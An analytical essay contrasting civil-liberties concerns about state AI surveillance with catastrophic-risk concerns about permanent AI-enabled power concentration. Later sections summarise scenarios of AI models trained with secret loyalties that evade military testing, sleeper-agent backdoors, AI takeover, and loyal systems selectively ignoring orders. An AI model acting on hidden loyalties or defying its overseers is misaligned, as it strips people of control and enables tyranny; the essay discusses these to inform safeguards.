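# State Abuse of Rights and Permanent Entrenchment as Rival Threat Models of AI Power

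## The two camps and what a threat model is

Artificial intelligence (AI) can concentrate power because whoever controls an AI system can watch, sort and act on people with far fewer staff than this work used to take. Two groups warn about this, but they fear different things. Digital-rights groups, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, defend privacy, free expression and equal treatment in the use of technology. Their main fear is a government that uses AI to harm individuals. Catastrophic-risk thinkers are researchers and advocates concerned mainly with global, permanent outcomes from AI. Many of them work at small organisations such as Forethought, a research group, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. They fear above all that a small group, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most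 capable AI models) or AI systems themselves will gain power that nobody can ever take back.

Both camps want limits on the same technology and sometimes on the same companies. But a law that addresses one threat can leave the other unchanged or even make it worse.

### Where digital-rights groups came from

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) came out of a failed criminal investigation. In 1990 the US Secret Service was hunting for copies of a telephone-company document describing how the 911 emergency system worked. Agents with a warrant took all the electronic equipment at Steve Jackson Games, a small publisher in Austin, Texas, along with copies of a forthcoming book. They found no trace of the document, returned the computers and pressed no charges. By then Steve Jackson had laid off nearly half the staff, and someone had opened and deleted private messages that outside users had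 left on the company's electronic bulletin board. Jackson looked for a civil-liberties group to take the case but found none that understood the technology. Mitch Kapor, John Perry Barlow and John Gilmore founded EFF that July and announced it on the same day as a lawsuit against the Secret Service. The court held, for the first time, that electronic mail deserves at least as much protection as a telephone call.

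EFF's second big case concerned Dan Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program on the internet. The US government listed encryption as a munition, and the State Department told Bernstein he would need an arms dealer's licence to post the program. EFF sued, the court ruled that software code is speech under the First Amendment, and the government changed its export rules. In both cases, a specific agency had already harmed a specific person, and a judge could do something about it. Much of the camp's thinking about AI still follows this pattern.

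Campaigns for new laws run alongside the lawsuits. While EU lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, more than 100 organisations and academics signed Access Now's *EU policymakers: regulate police technology!*, a joint statement with EDRi. They wanted bans on predictive policing, on harmful uses of AI in migration control and on several forms of biometric surveillance, which identifies or sorts people by their faces and other bodily traits. They also wanted police and border agencies to list their high-risk systems in a public database. They argued that officers who can detain people or refuse them asylum already have far more power than those people, and that AI widens the gap. They added that the data behind such systems reflect past discrimination, so the systems do the most harm to people the police already watch too closely.

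### Where catastrophic-risk thinkers came from

The other camp began in philosophy. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by scope (one person, a locality or all of humanity) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable disaster, or at least cope with its effects, while a terminal one kills them or irreversibly cripples their lives. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

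The most important word is "permanently". In Bostrom's scheme, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. He added that the same regime could be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted ethnic groups, who are the people a digital-rights lawyer would consider first.

Writing on AI risk has included tyranny from the beginning. In one paper, Bostrom imagined a small group that controls the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything, and uses it to set up a repressive world government. He suggested in the same paper that advanced surveillance might protect a misguided world government from revolt. Bostrom also described a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues goals its makers gave it by mistake. Alignment is the work of preventing that outcome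 by making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers and users intend.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study existential risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord listed "unrecoverable dystopia" alongside extinction and the collapse of civilisation as a way humanity could lose its future.

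Specialised work on humans who might seize power with AI is more recent, and there is very little of it. *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours' introduction to the problem, counts a few dozen people working on it at a handful of organisations, far fewer organisations than signed the single statement on police technology. It also counts one public round of grants as of September 2025, worth $4 million. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post, says perhaps a dozen people work on the problem full-time.

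### Two meanings of "power concentration"

Both camps use the phrase, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Digital-rights groups use it to describe markets and states as they are now. Amnesty International's *Breaking Up with Big Tech* (2025) applies it to Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. Facebook, only one of Meta's services, has 3.07 billion monthly users, about three in every eight people alive. Amnesty argues that people with no real alternative cannot refuse a company's terms, and so lose control over their data and what they see. It expects generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to entrench the same firms further, and asks governments to break up dominant companies where necessary.

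Other groups talk the same way. In *Cory Doctorow joins European civil society to demand rebalancing of digital power*, the British organisation Open Rights Group and 28 others object to Europe's reliance on a few dominant companies for its digital infrastructure. The Open Markets Institute, ARTICLE 19, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and others called power in generative AI "already highly concentrated" in a joint submission, which the institute presents in *Open Markets & Partner Civil Society Organisations Urge EU Regulators*.

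80,000 Hours has a much higher threshold. It agrees that power is concentrated today and calls this a problem in its own right, but notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. It fears a future in which a tiny number of people make all the important decisions. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They reserve the word "extreme" for concentration that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

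Amnesty treats Google as a leading example of concentrated power, but by 80,000 Hours' figures, Google would be evidence that power is still fairly widely spread. Neither organisation is mistaken, because Amnesty is asking who can mistreat people now, while 80,000 Hours is asking who might one day hold power that no one else can check.

### Six questions

A threat model is an account of who might do harm, to whom, by what means, for how long, and what could stop it. The term is familiar in computer security, and digital-rights groups teach the method to the public. EFF's data-protection guide, *Your Security Plan*, asks readers what they want to protect, from whom, how bad failure would be, how likely it is, how much trouble they will go to, and who their allies are. EFF's glossary entry *Threat model* explains that nobody can guard against every kind of trick, so people have to decide which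 threats to take seriously. That decision depends partly on values. EFF observes that some people find certain threats unacceptable at any likelihood, while others disregard high risks they don't see as a problem.

A threat to a whole society calls for a slightly different set of six questions: who acts, who suffers, by what means, how badly, for how long, and what could stop it. Duration is a separate question because the two camps disagree about it more than about anything else. EFF's guide treats it as part of severity, in a question about whether a home contains anything its owner could not replace. The new list drops likelihood because a threat model describes a possible event, and showing how probable that event is takes evidence. EFF also separates threats from their likelihood, with the example that a building might collapse in San Francisco or Stockholm, but the risk is far greater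 in San Francisco because it has earthquakes.

| Question | Digital-rights groups | Catastrophic-risk thinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Police, border and security agencies, and the companies that supply them | A head of state, the leaders of a frontier developer, or AI systems themselves |
| Who suffers? | Individuals, above all migrants, racialised people and others already under heavy surveillance | Almost everyone, including later generations |
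| By what means? | Biometric identification, predictive policing, purchased personal data, automated decisions | AI workforces that replace soldiers, officials and employees; AI with hidden loyalties; a runaway technical lead |
| How badly? | Loss of privacy, liberty, asylum, benefits or a fair trial | Loss of any say over the future, and possibly tyranny and mass atrocity |
| For how long? | Until a court, an election or a new law puts a stop to it, though for some victims the damage lasts a lifetime | Indefinitely |
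| What could stop it? | Bans, warrants, lawsuits, public registers, privacy statutes | Audits of AI models, security inside developers, protection for whistleblowers, wider access to the best AI, all in place beforehand |

The two camps have different starting points. EFF's guide discusses the adversary almost immediately. Bostrom's typology sorts dangers by outcome, without reference to an adversary, so a permanent tyrant and a large enough asteroid fall into the same category.

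### Where the contrast is too neat

Digital-rights groups worry about companies as well as the state. According to EFF's own history, the early threats came from government, and current ones also come from industry. EFF warns that the cost of computing power may leave AI "in the hands of a few large corporations", and it supports antitrust enforcement and open-source AI as remedies.

In practice, the corporate and governmental threats are often linked by the sale of personal data. Companies gather this data for advertising and, EFF notes, may sell it to anyone who wants it, including police. EFF reports that US Customs and Border Protection has bought data from the online advertising industry for surveillance, and that Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used a tool that maps millions of people's devices from purchased phone data. EFF therefore asks for a privacy law that covers all corporate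 surveillance and for an end to the "data broker loophole", which lets agencies buy data they might otherwise need a warrant to collect. Amnesty also addresses both threats, having signed the joint statement on police AI and written the case against Big Tech.

Catastrophic-risk thinkers also worry about governments, not only about rogue companies and rogue machines. One route to a coup that 80,000 Hours describes begins with developers training military AI to obey a head of state instead of the law. Some people in this camp worry mostly about the chief executive of an AI company, others mostly about a president. 80,000 Hours also concedes that closer government oversight of AI companies could make a corporate power grab harder and an official one easier, and a civil-liberties lawyer would suspect much the same. Stead and Hobbs list AI-enabled mass surveillance and targeted political repression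 among the ways a small group could disempower a majority. The catastrophic-risk camp therefore treats much of what digital-rights groups campaign against as a means of disempowering the majority.

A human seizure of power using AI also closely resembles a seizure of power by AI itself. The LessWrong post quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, who compares the two. In both scenarios, humanity develops superhuman AI, and the AI seizes power. In an AI takeover, it does so for itself because it is misaligned and power-seeking, while in an AI-enabled coup it does so for the small group that controls it.

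Despite their names, the camps differ more over whether power can become permanent than over who would abuse it. Amnesty also writes of companies that "entrench" themselves, but it means a position that competitors find hard to challenge and that a determined regulator could still dismantle. 80,000 Hours uses entrenchment to mean a regime that needs no human labour and fears no strike, and whose AI could carry a dictator's values forward after the dictator's death. Anyone who thinks such a regime is impossible will see little in the second threat model that the first does not already cover.

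### What AI can do in late 2026

Agencies can already buy location data and use facial recognition. A coup in which AI replaces soldiers and officials would need much more capable AI agents, systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little human direction. How capable AI is today therefore matters mostly for the catastrophic-risk side.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates agents by their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers took to finish them. On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models in November. The new version adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's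 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies also run some models they have not released.

AI now also speeds up its own development, which could turn a small lead into a large one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guesses that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues now forecast that, unless developers deliberately slow down, some time in 2027 a company will do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers alone.

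Models still lag in judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it is weaker evidence against the overall trend, since by Naam's account OpenAI's internal figure still grew between June and October, though much more slowly than forecast. Running a ministry or an army is probably closer to the messy work in Naam's data than to a programming task that a computer can mark.

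## State abuse of individual rights

Every state intrudes on people's lives. Police search houses, tax offices ask banks for records and border guards compare faces with passports, and few digital-rights groups want all of this to stop. These groups use a test from human-rights law to distinguish abuse from ordinary government. A state may interfere with a right such as privacy only if the interference has a legal basis, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim.

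The legal basis must be a publicly accessible rule with foreseeable effects, and it must limit what officials may do. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists the legitimate aims, which include national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. To establish necessity, the state must show what judges call a "pressing social need", not just that the intrusion is useful. Proportionality requires weighing the intrusion against the aim, so a method that police may use to find a kidnapper can be unlawful for finding a litterer. An intrusion that fails any one of these conditions violates the right.

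EFF's *Necessary and Proportionate* (2025) summarises 13 principles that apply this reasoning to communications surveillance. More than 400 organisations have signed them. According to an earlier text of the principles, hosted by RSF (Reporters Without Borders), the signatories thought them necessary because the labour needed to monitor people, which used to restrain governments alongside the law, has been shrinking.

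### Glukhin v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights applied the test to police use of facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Russian police arrested the activist Konstantin Kotov for repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. Eleven days later Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov holding a banner. A police anti-extremism unit found photographs and a video of his protest on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in them identified Glukhin, but the police worked out who he was in less than two days. A week after the protest they arrested him at an underground station and, by his account, told him that facial-recognition cameras had picked him out.

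Russians may protest alone without notifying anyone, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that Glukhin's cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283. An appeal court held that the peacefulness of the protest was irrelevant.

The Strasbourg judges first had to decide whether there had been an interference with Glukhin's private life. Russian law did not require police to record their use of facial recognition or tell anyone about it, so Glukhin could not prove they had used it on him. The judges accepted his account because nothing else explained how quickly the police had found him, and because the government did not deny it. Following earlier cases, they also treated a police record of a person as an interference with private life even if it covers only what the person did in public.

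The judges accepted that Russian law gave the police a basis for what they did, although they rejected one of the laws Russia cited because it covers only crimes and Glukhin's offence was administrative. But the remaining laws allowed the processing of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which could mean any court case. They set no limits on whom the police could target, and the government pointed to no procedure for authorising or supervising searches. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, reads the judgment as finding that the law failed the test for quality of law, but the judges said only that they had "strong doubts" about it. They left that question unsettled and assumed, for the sake of argument, that the police were pursuing a legitimate aim.

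The case depended on whether Russia's use of facial recognition was necessary. The judges held that facial recognition is so intrusive that it needs a high level of justification, and that live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, needs the highest. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which have special protection. Russia's only justification was a minor offence that involved no violence, damage or obstruction. The judges unanimously found violations of the rights to private life and free expression, and awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages plus costs. By then Russia had left the Convention and stopped communicating with the court.

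The judgment is narrower than its reception suggests. The judges expressly declined to decide whether police use of facial recognition can be justified in general, which Cocito regards as a missed opportunity. If a city used the same cameras only to look for murder suspects, under a detailed law and with a judge's approval, the court might well accept it. Many digital-rights groups would rather not leave this to courts to decide case by case. In their joint statement, Access Now and others asked for a complete ban on biometric identification in public places, live or after the fact, "by all actors, without exception". Their position makes sense if one expects courts to rule years late, as they did for Glukhin, while live facial recognition spreads to more cameras. Moscow had about 3,000 cameras with live facial recognition in 2017. By September 2020, all of its roughly 175,000 cameras had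 it.

### The harms

Glukhin was one of many people police detained after a protest had ended. The judgment quotes OVD-Info, a Russian human-rights project, which counted 219 such cases in 2018. From 2020 the practice became widespread. Police took people from their workplaces and university classes, and one person from a school lesson. OVD-Info noticed that the authorities did not use facial recognition on a mass scale against fare dodgers or jaywalkers, and concluded that the technology's main purpose was to persecute political opponents.

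People who expect the police to identify them stay home from protests, a harm that lawyers call a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because a decision not to protest leaves no record. The conditions for it also exist in the United States. Gorski and Toomey (2026), both lawyers at the ACLU, write in *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it* that federal agents have been collecting licence-plate data and faceprints from some of the people who protest against them or document their activities.

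Much of the problem of wrongful identification comes from searching everyone for something rare. Suppose an agency searches the records of ten million people for a thousand who are planning violence, using a system that correctly classifies 99% of the planners and 99% of everyone else. It will find 990 of the thousand, but it will also flag about 100,000 innocent people. Better models would reduce that number without removing the underlying problem. Military systems can also mistake satire for a genuine threat, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) adds that an analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one. People who are wrongly flagged may lose an immigration benefit or be placed on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge.

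Some discrimination comes from error, as when a model associates Black or Muslim identities with violence, another of the Brennan Center's examples. But even a perfectly accurate system can discriminate if officials use it to target a chosen group. Records that the ACLU obtained under freedom-of-information law confirm that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has repeatedly bought phone location data and licence-plate records to pursue immigrant communities. The joint statement on police technology predicts that all such systems will reinforce discrimination. That is probably too strong as a general claim, but it is a reasonable warning about policing and migration.

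In the ICE case, people had given their data for quite different reasons. Digital-rights groups consider this change of purpose a harm in itself. It also produces the hardest cases for their concept of abuse, because the agencies may not be breaking any law.

### When the state buys the data

Customs and Border Protection has bought advertising data, which often comes from ordinary phone apps such as video games, dating services and fitness trackers. Cox obtained an internal document showing that the agency used this data to track people's precise movements over time (*CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples' Movements*, 2026). About 70 members of Congress asked for an investigation into ICE's purchases of location data. The same month, the FBI told the Senate that it also still buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th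 Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

The armed forces are also customers. Just Security collects the known examples:

- US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from several consumer apps, one of them a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.
- The Defense Intelligence Agency receives location data from smartphones, including phones in the United States.
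- Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes browsing history.

Nobody outside the government knows the full scale of its data purchases. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published its first report on the intelligence agencies' purchases, with some figures on volume and spending. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, points out that the report widens the transparency gap between those agencies and federal law enforcement, and wants Congress to require law enforcement to disclose its purchases too.

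The government would generally need a warrant to demand the same records from a phone company. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of a phone's location history counts as a search. In June 2026, the Court extended this to a few hours of data in *Chatrie v. United States* (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan reasoned for the 6–3 majority that people do not share private information for third parties to pass on freely to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

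Agencies reply that *Carpenter* covers only data that the government compels a company to hand over, and that buying data involves no compulsion. Kagan's sentence is in tension with this reply, but *Chatrie* also concerned records that police had demanded, so it did not settle whether an agency may buy what it could not seize without a warrant. Bills to close this gap have so far not become law.

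Human-rights law handles the problem better because its protections don't apply only when the state compels someone to hand over data. The Moscow police compelled nobody to provide the pictures of Glukhin, which were public on Telegram. Storing and using them still interfered with his private life, and the state had to justify it. A European judge who applied the same reasoning to an American data purchase would probably find the legal basis weak. ODNI's 2024 framework calls for extra protection for "sensitive" commercial data but does not specify that location data is sensitive. Each agency decides for itself what counts as a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information and which safeguards to apply. The government would find it even harder to show necessity, since most people in a bulk dataset are not suspected of anything.

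Not every purchase is an abuse. The Strasbourg court has not treated mass surveillance as unlawful in all circumstances, and a narrow programme with independent approval and prompt deletion could be lawful. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who considers the department's existing policies on AI sufficient. The Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. But the department does not count its bulk purchases as mass surveillance, so this assurance does not rule them out.

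Under this test, an act is "lawful but abusive" if domestic law permits it but the state could not justify it as necessary and proportionate. The United States has no court to enforce the test. According to Tech Policy Press, the country is also not bound by any enforceable international commitment that would limit AI-enabled mass surveillance. Foreigners are worse off than Americans because the domestic argument is mostly about Americans' rights.

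### From scattered records to a profile

Purchased location data often has no name attached. It might show that a phone is at one address at night and another on weekdays, at a clinic on Tuesday and at a rally on Saturday. Identifying the owner takes work, which until recently protected most people because nobody had a reason to spend an afternoon on them.

Software has helped governments link data about people for years. According to Just Security, analysts using older systems first sorted information into categories such as names and phone numbers, and the software then linked datasets that shared an entry. ICE has used one such tool, made by Palantir, to find connections between people across government and commercial databases. The result can be a "pattern of life", an account of someone's routines and contacts.

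Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, remove two of the constraints. They can read reports, transcripts and social media posts that nobody has sorted first, and they can match records without a shared name or number by recognising people from the content and style of their writing. In studies that Just Security cites, LLM agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some participants in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details. Other studies found that LLMs can infer political views from text that never mentions those views.

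An analyst can also search in reverse, starting with a characteristic rather than a suspect and asking for everyone who has it, such as those likely to attend a protest against ICE. This seems the more serious change. A warrant names a person or a place, and the procedure assumes that suspicion comes before the search, whereas a reverse search produces the suspicion.

There is solid evidence that agencies buy bulk data and that AI models can analyse it, but much less public evidence that agencies use the models for this. Gorski and Toomey cite *New York Times* reporting that the Pentagon wanted AI for the "collection and analysis" of bulk commercial data on Americans, including location and web browsing. The Pentagon was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight other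 companies to put their AI on its classified networks. In September, Cox revealed that Border Patrol units analyse the financial data of people not suspected of any particular crime and have local police pull them over. This shows that officials will act on a profile alone, whatever software produced it.

### Why the state comes first

Digital-rights advocates object to police buying location data, even though a hedge fund may buy the same data, because the state can use it to coerce people. This is also their main argument for ranking the state first among threats. A hedge fund that learns who went to a rally can trade on the information, but a government can arrest the attendees, deport them or use force. Michael Hayden, who used to run the NSA and the CIA, said of phone records that "we kill people based on metadata".

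The state also helps decide what is lawful. Gorski and Toomey note that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the executive branch often decided this in secret. Earlier, during the Vietnam War, the US Army used about 1,500 agents against civil-rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

One objection is that this focus on the state overlooks private power. Companies collected the data that agencies later bought, and they build the tools. They can also harm people without the state's help, by shutting them out of services they depend on or by manipulating what they see.

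One reply in digital-rights groups' own work is that the surveillance industry is part of the state apparatus. Quintin (2026), in *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree*, calls surveillance companies "a key enabler" of human-rights violations and argues that, as long as they exist, their data will be irresistible to anti-democratic forces. The joint statement on police technology similarly argues that when companies supply AI for policing, their profit motive influences decisions that should be governed by law. Governments also strengthen the market. EFF reports that ODNI has proposed a central marketplace where intelligence agencies could buy brokers' data more easily.

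Another reply is that protecting people should not be left to companies either. EFF criticised OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon partly because it forbids only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance of Americans, while the government has long described much of what it collects as incidental. EFF also objected to letting a few chief executives or Pentagon officials set the limits of privacy. Gorski and Toomey agree, noting that the parties to a contract can change it at any time and in secret. Both organisations want Congress to set the limits.

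Harms that companies cause on their own need a different remedy. For these, the camp supports EFF's proposed privacy law and Amnesty's call to break up dominant technology companies, neither of which depends on a company having links with the police.

These replies answer most of the objection. They cover companies that sell to the state, set terms for it or dominate a market. In all three cases, though, someone other than the company still holds the power to arrest and use force, and a legislature or a court can still give the company orders. EFF comes closest to the other camp's fear when it recalls OpenAI's promise not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and argues that mass surveillance is such a use, but even there the power ends up with the government. This threat model doesn't really account for a company whose leaders could use AI to coerce people themselves and ignore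 the legislature and the courts.

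## Permanent rule by a small group

Catastrophic-risk thinkers worry about several cases, including a company whose leaders themselves coerce people and ignore the courts. Other cases involve a president, a general or a few officials in charge of a national AI project.

### What counts as extreme

Stead and Hobbs's definition has three parts, and a scenario must meet all of them. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire economic, political or military power, or control over what people know. Second, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes entrenched, creating "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

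An actor could acquire this power by having better AI than anyone else. That lead might develop over years, within months if AI starts improving itself, or overnight if someone hacks a system or seizes it by force. An actor could also gain power by controlling hardware. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Finally, an actor might be better able to exploit AI that others also have, as a government with a large security service would be.

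The group meets the second condition only if it uses its power, for instance by cancelling elections, capturing most of the economy's income, coercing people with automated weapons or deciding what they get to read.

Entrenchment depends on removing the checks that used to make power reversible. Rulers have needed generals and officials who could turn against them, and chief executives have needed boards and senior managers. Ordinary people could withhold their labour, rivals could catch up, and leaders eventually died. Stead and Hobbs think AI could weaken each of these checks. They add that a society might come to depend on its AI systems too heavily to switch them off safely.

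A dominant search company, for example, has influence over what people see, and AI helps it keep that influence. But it fails the second and third conditions, because most of its users can still vote, work and organise against it, and a regulator or a better product could end its dominance.

A present-day police state is a harder case because it may have disempowered nearly everyone within its borders, with harms as severe as any that digital-rights groups describe. It still falls outside the definition because its ruler depends on soldiers and police, will die one day and has foreign rivals. AI may also have had little to do with how the ruler gained power. Elsewhere in the same post, Stead and Hobbs write of *global* disempowerment. If "a majority of people" means most of humanity, a dictatorship over even the most populous country would not qualify. The definition sorts regimes by whether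 recovery is possible, as Bostrom did with his ten-year Reich, rather than by how much suffering they cause, so someone in one of that country's prisons might find the exclusion perverse.

The third case, a developer with a large and growing lead in AI, worries the camp most. It meets only the first condition, since the developer has not yet used its lead against anyone. The definition works badly as a legal test because by the time all three conditions hold, it is too late to act. Nobody can observe irreversibility directly either, since a regime in its fifth year looks much the same whether it will last ten years or a thousand. The definition is more useful as a list of stages at which someone could still interrupt the process, which is one of the uses Stead and Hobbs intend.

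### Routes to a coup

The most detailed account of how a small group might use AI to seize power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each working around the clock. They acknowledge that AI was far less capable than this when they wrote.

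The report identifies three dangers: leaders replacing soldiers and officials with AI that openly obeys them, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to AI.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve a particular person or group. In Forethought's scenario, a leading company builds AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management persuades them that these would hurt productivity. The AI will therefore do things that human staff might have refused to do or leaked to the press, such as making the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. This could be unethical without being illegal. That generation designs its successor and passes the loyalty on. Eventually the company supplies AI to the armed forces, whose tests find nothing wrong, and at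 a chosen moment the systems act for the chief executive.

Hadshar has since pointed out that the last step might be much quieter, because the loyal systems could ignore some orders and follow others without anyone having to seize the radio stations.

Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, which shows that a developer can plant a hidden goal in a model. That doesn't establish that the goal would survive being passed through several generations of models or get past a military's own tests. Forethought expects careful testing but thinks an agency could easily miss a secret loyalty if the developer's technology was well ahead of its own. It therefore wants independent auditors to check the models, their training data and their training code for hidden loyalties.

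Exclusive access to the best AI does not require hidden goals. Only a few organisations build frontier AI, and rising costs or a government takeover of the field could reduce that number further. Once AI can do AI research, the leading project might pull well ahead of the rest. Someone at the top could then restrict the best model to a few people for security or productivity reasons. These reasons may be good ones, which makes the problem harder to address. Those few people would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that no rival, regulator or colleague could match.

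A small group could use advanced AI to develop new weapons without human engineers who might blow the whistle, or to hack the autonomous weapons a state already has. They could also work more slowly, looking for gaps in the constitution and planning propaganda. They wouldn't need to control a whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup when they could stop other units from intervening. Forethought proposes sharing the most capable systems among several independent parties.

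Developers, officials and heads of state are all candidates because each has a power the others lack. A chief executive controls how a company trains its models and can hide loyalties in them, but has no army. A head of state commands an army and can press for military AI that obeys the president over the law, but has to do this more or less openly and relies on others to build the systems. Military officials and the heads of a national AI project decide which systems to buy or who may use them. Exclusive access to advanced AI would help any of them make up for what they lack. A president could ask it which military systems would support a coup, and a chief executive could use it to conceal secret loyalties more thoroughly.

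### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar also thinks that power could become extremely concentrated without anyone seizing it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems from large technology companies, and the systems favour people who approve of those companies. Few people have jobs, so voters back whoever offers the best handouts. Most voters are getting richer, but a handful of people decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears about both.

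Much of this risk comes from wealth. Today, a billionaire who wants more work done has to find skilled people willing to do it, new workers take about twenty years to raise, and organisations become unwieldy beyond a certain size. AI removes most of these limits, since anyone with enough money and computing power can make more copies of it. The wealthy would then be able to turn money into labour, and labour into influence, much faster than they can now. Meanwhile, most people's ability to work, the one valuable thing nobody can confiscate from them, would lose its value. Governments would still have a duty to serve their citizens, but as 80,000 Hours points out, they would no longer depend on taxes from productive workers.

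The other driver is confusion. Hadshar worries that people might not understand what was happening, either because powerful people were misleading them or because events were moving too fast. Otherwise, one would expect them to join forces to prevent it, since almost nobody wants a few people to hold all the power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the problem of speed. If AI compressed a century of technological change into a decade, people would be roughly in the position of a society that lived through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

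80,000 Hours combines these forces in a story about an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds AI that can do research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development under a nine-member council, and Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's computer systems. The president proposes blocking an Apex merger, but the proposal fails after the council's economic models predict disaster. By 2035 the executives could take over outright, but they don't need to, because their AI already drafts the proposals, evaluates them and filters the news about them.

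Hadshar's argument is much closer to what Amnesty says about Google than the coup scenarios are. It depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work. She concedes that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range of historical precedent.

The Apex story is also less vulnerable to the common objection that militaries would never deploy AI they had not tested thoroughly, because it does not require an army to malfunction. But a slow process gives journalists, competitors and voters more time to notice, and the story works only if the same few companies come to control nearly all sources of information. Nothing in the story makes the outcome permanent, so permanence needs a separate argument.

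### Whether it could last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists several reasons past tyrannies have ended: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and technological or social changes that favoured new values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could protect an institution from such causes of change. In a summary of the work, also titled *AGI and lock-in*, they write that the resulting "ultra-stable institutions" could pursue almost any values, good or bad.

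The regime would have to avoid a succession crisis. When a dictator dies, deputies fight over the job, and whoever wins reinterprets the founder's wishes. Written instructions have never prevented this because they leave so much out. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve whole minds. The preserved mind might be an AI that knows exactly what the ruler wanted, or even a computer emulation of the ruler's brain. The regime could consult it on new questions long after the ruler's death.

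But someone still has to control the preserved mind. Whoever repairs or upgrades it gets a chance to change it, which is a succession problem in another form. A group of rulers would also have to agree on whose wishes the AI should follow. These difficulties are smaller for a single ruler whose AI maintains itself, so the premise is more plausible for one dictator than for a junta.

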